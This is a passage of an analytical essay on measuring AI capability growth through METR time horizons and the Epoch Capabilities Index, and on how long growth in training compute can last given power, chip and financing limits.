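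Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this especially weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI spent most of its research and training compute that year on experiments. The idea behind the second version is still plausible, since large runs have exposed errors that small ones missed, but the data can't show how strong the effect is.

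The historical rate of algorithmic progress doesn't settle the question either, because companies were increasing both staff and experimental compute. Tadepalli cites estimates that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3 times a year since late 2022. A combined measure of research effort, with two thirds of the weight on experimental compute and one third on staff, grew about 3.2 times a year. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency therefore took roughly a threefold yearly increase in research effort. If new ideas get harder to find, as Tadepalli's model assumes, progress would slow under constant effort, and a slowdown in compute would weaken the larger source of growth in effort.

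## How fast have capabilities improved?

Two measures of AI capabilities dominate the discussion. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Both have risen quickly since 2024. But they rely mainly on tasks that a program can grade, and models do much worse on work that a person has to judge.

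### From a success curve to a time horizon

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs, so it is a gauge of difficulty. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that marks the result.
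2. It pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. It gives each AI model the same instructions and runs it six times on every task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

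Suppose the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours then has a 67% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. The gap can be about that large for real models. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives a time horizon of about sixteen hours at 50% success, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four hours at 80%.

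The choice of curve seems to matter fairly little. Ord suggests that models fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, which implies a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to a set of mathematical programming problems. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. According to the paper, however, a horizon should not be treated as a constant of the model, because it depends on the tasks and on the people who set the human times.

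The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, and its chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that across METR's whole data set, a model's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. Models therefore tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and running one again often won't help.

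### The doubling time has shortened

In its first results, published in March 2025, METR found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

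In early 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements again, using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the resulting doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
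|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 update | With much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10× |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models on both of METR's task suites, but the size of the speed-up depends on the suite. With the enlarged suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

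The November figure is almost the same as the original suite's 109 days, so the fast pace has continued, but there is no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

Progress in 2026 is a fair test of the faster trend because forecasters had already recorded what the slower one implied. At the start of the year, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher had made forecasts for the year about a month earlier and already found them much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. Tenfold yearly growth would have given about 50 hours by the end of the year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the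 pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November update shows no slowdown so far.

### How Epoch AI puts many tests on one scale

A single test can measure progress only for a while, because scores near 0% or 100% barely change as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so those two tests can't show much further improvement.

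The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of tests together. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(K − D)))

K is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, excluding models with results on three or fewer tests.

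The method depends on overlap between tests. If old models had taken only an easy test and new models only a hard one, researchers couldn't tell how far apart the two groups were. A model from the intervening years that took both tests links the two groups, because its scores show how much harder the second test is. With enough such links, researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

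The scale has no natural unit or zero, so only differences between values on it are meaningful. Doubling every K and D while halving every *a* would leave the predicted test scores unchanged. The researchers fixed the scale by giving one easy test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and Epoch AI stretches and shifts the result to produce the published index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

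The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress.

A single score per model is a simplification because models are better at some kinds of tasks than others. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 when Epoch AI counts only mathematics tests and 164 when it counts only software engineering tests, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. That six-point gap between Astra's scores equals five months of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better on a programming test, and worse on a test that used images, than their overall capability predicted. Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

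### Why one trend is exponential and the other is straight

METR's chart shows exponential growth and Epoch AI's shows a straight line, but the two agree quite well. In both formulas, an extra point of ability (α or K) multiplies the odds of success on a given task or test by a fixed factor, and both kinds of ability have risen at a roughly steady rate. METR's chart shows exponential growth because METR converts ability into time by raising 2 to the power α/β, which grows exponentially when the exponent rises steadily.

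Ho and colleagues checked the match directly. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, which gives this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69K − 4.58)

Their capability score of 1.60 for GPT-4 converts to a time horizon of just under four minutes, and their score of 2.65 for GPT-5 converts to three hours. METR's own estimates are about three and a half minutes and three and a half hours. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year on this scale, so the formula implies that time horizons grew 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months.

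Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends partly on the unit. If the best model has a one-hour time horizon and horizons double every four months, the best model will have an eight-hour horizon a year later and a 64-hour horizon a year after that. Progress measured in hours accelerates sharply, from seven hours added in the first year to 56 in the second, but progress measured in doublings or ECI points is the same in both years. A reader who sees only the chart in hours could be alarmed by a trend that is steady on the other scale. Marcus makes a related point about Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon caused a stir online in May 2026 even though its ECI score was close to the existing trend.

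Progress sped up around 2024 on both METR's time horizon and the ECI. The doubling time of METR's horizon fell from about seven months to between three and four. On the ECI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year, more than twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, those rates imply doublings every 4.3 months and every ten months. Reasoning training probably explains much of the difference.

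Evidence of a second speed-up comes from inside the companies, while the public ECI trend has stayed straight. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year. METR's separate investigation at Anthropic found a larger change. The company's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

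### Unrealistic tasks and uncertain human times

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program marks each one, so they can't be very open-ended. The model doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone else, it rarely has to manage a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR's researchers listed these differences in their original paper.

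METR largely accepts the point about the level of ability. Its researchers found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR also says its human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and that an employee who knows the code would be faster. It defends the trend more firmly, because it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different absolute levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

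That defence also has limits, because a time horizon means little unless the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for models. It predicts this well on METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and that a later study found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work.

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate. Human times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or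 more, METR had timed people on only five.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), tested how much these uncertainties matter. METR treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and guessed times, and carried the uncertainty through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

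The doubling time is still reliable because most such errors affect every model alike. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too long by the same factor and the slope on a logarithmic chart stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional's, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. If recorded times rose only as the 0.9 power of an average professional's times, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 3.2.

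This answers much of Witkin's objection to the sample as it applies to the pace of improvement, but a claim that a particular model can do "a week's work" could still easily be wrong by a factor of two. Estimates for single models are also noisy because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to set an upper bound on its ability, and by early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. In May, METR warned that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

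### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula, where t is the human time, with a flexible curve fitted to the data, which could rise faster at some task lengths than at others.

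The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. The new method also predicted results more accurately than METR's on tasks not used for fitting, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

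They do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results supports it. When they ignored human time and plotted a rescaled estimate of each model's ability, the points nearly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's method uses results on all the tasks to place each model, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on the overall line. The published figures seem to work better as an ability score than as a literal number of minutes.

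The tasks in this analysis took people at most about 30 hours. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks or months, a range the models of late 2026 have already reached. If difficulty again starts to rise more slowly with task length, time horizons could increase sharply with little real improvement. If it starts to rise faster, horizons could stall while models continue to get better.

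### Reliability and real work

Marcus points out that a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and argues that a chart built on it doesn't address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It hasn't measured a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

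Figures from real work cast some doubt on that expectation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given low success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

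If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, METR's formula implies that the 50% time horizon rose from roughly 54 minutes in March to 2 hours and 20 minutes in October. It doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon barely moved, from 13 minutes to 17. This is a long extrapolation from only two groups of tasks, but Naam similarly estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous and impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google.

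Naam calculates that estimates based on ECI and METR's benchmark are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. Part of the gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. A company's own estimates likely reflect specialists who know the project, and they may finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even if specialists were ten times faster, the benchmarks would still overstate what models reliably do at work by a factor of three or four.

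Naam also says that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. This is the most serious evidence against reading METR's trend as the pace of useful progress, but it isn't decisive. Researchers may give the agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, which would hide improvement, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. A benchmark avoids that problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but those tasks are less like real work.

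The agents' success also varied with the kind of work: they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. Epoch AI ran a smaller test using real tasks from its own staff's work, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

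### Weak judgment, strong mathematics

METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the broader tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

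Models are probably worse at judgment than at programming because reinforcement learning needs automatic scores, and there is no quick way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing. They may still be improving from a low level, but one round of results can't show how fast. METR would have to repeat these tests on later models to show whether judgment is improving more slowly than programming or just started further behind.

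Mathematics is at the other extreme. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other proofs followed, including some from Google.

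Most benchmarks couldn't have shown this kind of ability because their questions have known answers, although Epoch AI has one made up of unsolved mathematical problems. METR's time horizon can't measure it either, because it relies on the average times of people who succeeded, and nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than a century and a half. The result is strong evidence that models can now contribute to work beyond what unaided experts have achieved, at least with a mathematician guiding them and a computer checking the steps. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly they are improving, since one success can't establish a rate, or of how they would do in fields where no such check exists.

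## How long can compute growth last, and what follows if it slows?

Capabilities rose quickly while training compute was growing about 10% a month, so forecasts of further progress depend on how long that growth can last. The supply of chips and electricity would probably allow it to continue at that rate until 2030. Paying for it will be harder, because the cost of the largest systems has been more than doubling each year.

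In an older report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow and developers to have to turn to other approaches, including more specialised systems. Developers instead kept multiplying the compute they used.

### What physical limits allow

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would permit by 2030.

| Limit | Supply assumed | Largest run, in FLOP |
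|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the training system | Current chip networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the limits together, the study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if someone paid for it. That is 400 times Grok 4's estimated compute. Growth of 10% a month from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would reach that level in October 2030. Fivefold yearly growth would reach it in the spring of 2029 and pass 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, which is above the top of the study's range for electricity. The study therefore supports 10% a month for the rest of the decade much better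 than it supports the faster trend.

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on compute growth. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. However, more efficient chips should do four times as much calculation per watt, 8-bit arithmetic should double that, and training for three times as long would spread the energy use over more days. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Large aluminium smelters, which are among the most power-hungry industrial sites, draw about 1 gigawatt.

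Power capacity has grown faster than this study assumed. It projected about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States by 2030. By May 2026, forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. Together, that would be at least a third of the total projected for 2030.

The bottlenecks in chip production in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor. Supply has kept up reasonably well since then. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, which is consistent with that projection, and Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly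 triple in 2026.

Delays inside the training system matter only for larger runs. Each adjustment to a model depends on the one before, and a larger model needs more sequential operations for each one. Developers can process more text between adjustments, but beyond a certain amount this helps little, so adding chips eventually stops making the run faster.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A longer training run does more computation but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of *g* a year, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date does useful work proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g.

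Epoch AI uses yearly gains of 3-fold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for the computing power a dollar buys. *g* is then ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, which gives a best training run length of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of the largest language model runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they would reach the best length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

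Without the contribution of longer training runs, fivefold yearly growth in compute would be about 3.6-fold, or 11% a month. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown more slowly, doubling every nine months, or 8% a month. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster or linking more sites for one run.

Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same formula gives a best training run length of only 4.6 months. GPT-4.5's run, which lasted an estimated 90 to 165 days, may already have been about as long as was worthwhile.

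### Bigger projects take longer to build

The size of the largest data centre will probably stop growing for about a year. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites planned for the following winter, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, would each have the computing power of about 3.5 million H100s or more, which would bring the maximum size back to its trend. A pause in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

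Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds roughly a year between planning and use. Investors then wait longer to see whether one expansion has paid off before they fund the next. On this estimate, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, rather than 2030 as the earlier trend implied.

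Spending has not slowed yet. That forecast started from growth of 2.2 times a year in OpenAI's compute spending, and by November 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at 3 times. Developers have also started committing money before they see the returns. The longest delays, for new chip factories, apply to investments of around $300 billion, so 2026 was too early to test the most important part of the argument.

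### What happens when the leading companies run out of room

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the chip industry grows only until they use most of its output. Quadrupling their compute every year after that would require the world's AI investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI assumes this investment will be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, or 7–8% of today's world GDP. It thinks investment could grow that fast only if AI greatly sped up the economy. Without that speedup, it still doesn't expect AI progress to stop, because chips would improve and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

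### Who can pay

Five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centres, have paid for much of the expansion. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Their operations generated $542.9 billion in cash, up 29%. Investment therefore exceeded operating cash, which had not happened in any earlier year of the data, which begin in 2011.

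The $14 billion shortfall is small for companies of this size, and they can borrow. Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. But they can no longer increase investment much faster than cash flow without outside money. If investment grew 29% a year and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, their purchases of computing power would grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, or about 5% a month.

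Analysts expect even less. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is $777 billion for 2026, $1.1 trillion for 2027, and then almost no growth up to 2030. But these forecasts have a poor record. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to around $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Analysts seem to count only the projects that companies have announced, so their forecasts for the years after 2027 are probably too low.

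Anthropic's stock market filing of November 2026 discloses commitments to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The rest extends as far as 2045. Broadcom accounts for about $161 billion, Google for $121 billion, SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion and Amazon for $110 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments* (2026). The total excludes at least $125 billion more that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed amount.

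The near-term part looks affordable. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what falls due within a year. It was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter, and contracts it has already signed would raise that by about 75%. Customers also wanted more capacity than it had booked, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices.

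Later payments depend on revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute and is targeting revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. At the same ratio, it would spend about $115 billion on compute that year, which means spending would grow 1.75 times a year from the third quarter of 2026. With cheaper chips, computing power would grow about 2.5 times a year, or 8% a month. Faster growth would require higher revenue, thinner margins or more money from investors.

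Investors have been willing to finance the growth in compute, with help from suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, an expansion the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest and the unprotected debt pays 8.5%, so investors took some of the risk but charged more for it. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

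That seems right for the next year or two, but the guarantees don't remove the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a second deal, worth $63 billion, in which Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. It also quotes finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who says such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Disappointing AI revenue would hurt Anthropic, its suppliers and their lenders at the same time. Supplier guarantees could therefore prolong compute growth but make the eventual slowdown more abrupt.

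Weak demand is not limiting compute growth for now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold.

### Nesov's forecast

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov separates compute growth due to larger budgets from growth due to better chips. OpenAI's 2022 system for training GPT-4 had about 24,000 chips. He expected the company's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000–500,000 much faster chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times the computing power. That works out to 3.55-fold growth a year, mostly from higher spending. The Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion, and the cost of the largest systems had been rising 2.35-fold a year.

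At that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure barely plausible and the second out of reach unless AI has become far more valuable by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as the amount a dollar buys, which increases about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

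In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would reach the equivalent of a million H100s that November, which matches the first part of Nesov's forecast. The system he forecast for 2028 is less certain, because it would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, four times that of the largest site planned for the start of that year.

One reader thought the forecast's growth rate of 1.4 times a year was too low, because chip factories would keep expanding and chipmakers' profit margins would shrink. The reader expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. Nesov replied that cutting margins could lower the cost of a system by at most about 60%, and only once. At 1.4 times a year, that cut would save less than three years out of 22.

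Compute growth would also slow more gradually than the forecast suggests, because companies keep their old chips. If a company's stock of compute triples in a year, two thirds of it is new. Suppose the company then holds its spending constant, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, and no chips wear out. Its stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with annual growth slowly approaching 1.4-fold. After four years the company has 7.6 times as much compute as it started with, while a new system has 3.8 times as much as one bought for the same price four years earlier.

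### Three paths over four years

The difference between the growth rates has a very large effect within four years. The table starts from Nesov's estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for leading 2026 models and a training system costing $25 billion. It assumes that training runs stay the same length and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year.

| Growth in training compute | Increase over four years | Size of run | Cost of the system | Reducible error left |
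|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 625× | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $4.1 trillion | 32% |
| 10% a month | 97× | 10²⁹ FLOP | $630 billion | 44% |
| 1.4 times a year | 3.8× | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $25 billion | 79% |

On the top path, one training system would cost more than three times what analysts expect the hyperscalers to invest in all of 2030. With growth of 10% a month, it would cost about half of that year's investment. This is possible, particularly if several companies share a system or analysts' forecasts are again too low, but it would require much higher AI revenue than today's. A mixed path seems more likely than any of the three. For example, two years at 10% a month followed by two at 1.4 times a year would multiply compute by 19.

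The last column uses the corrected scaling law and assumes enough training data. It leaves out algorithmic progress, which also depends on compute.

### A model linking compute to task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include both effects. They start from two equations:

- Y = F(AC)
- dA/dt = k A^(1−β) E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so AC is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much research speeds up when E increases, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *k* is a constant.

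The derivation uses growth rates in the logarithmic sense, so fivefold yearly growth is ln 5, or 1.61, and half of it is 2.24 times a year. Let *s* be the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. Then:

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

The growth rate of A is kE^λ/A^β. It can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which gives:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

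If a company keeps the same split between training and experiments, C and E both grow at the rate of its total research compute, *g*. Substituting gives the main result:

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so *s* must have been constant over that period. If it remains constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

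The paper estimates *s* at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together they make horizon growth 0.885 times compute growth. Applied to the three paths, starting from the 40-hour horizon that METR measured in November 2026, this gives:

| Growth in research compute | Time for horizon to double | Increase over four years | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 5.8 months | about 300× | 6 working years |
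| 10% a month | 8.2 months | 57× | 14 working months |
| 1.4 times a year | 28 months | 3.3× | just over 3 working weeks |

These figures show how strongly the model ties progress to compute, but they are not a good guide to 2026. Under the model, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow more than thirteenfold a year, far above any published estimate.

### How well the model fits

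If *s* is constant, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute across models trained with the same methods at different sizes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, which gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude in compute.

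A fit with a single slope for all the models and benchmarks had an R² of 0.906, though the largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger models with too little data for their size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error under the 2022 scaling law, which raised R² to 0.949.

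The adjusted slope of 0.454 means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The informal 2025 estimate of a fivefold increase combined the effects of more compute and better methods, so compute alone should have a smaller effect.

The test still only weakly supports the whole model. It covers two families and examines only training compute, not the link between experiments and algorithms. Any model with a constant *s* would pass it. The historical trends can't show whether the model is right either, because staff and data grew steadily over the same years.

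### How long a slowdown would delay progress

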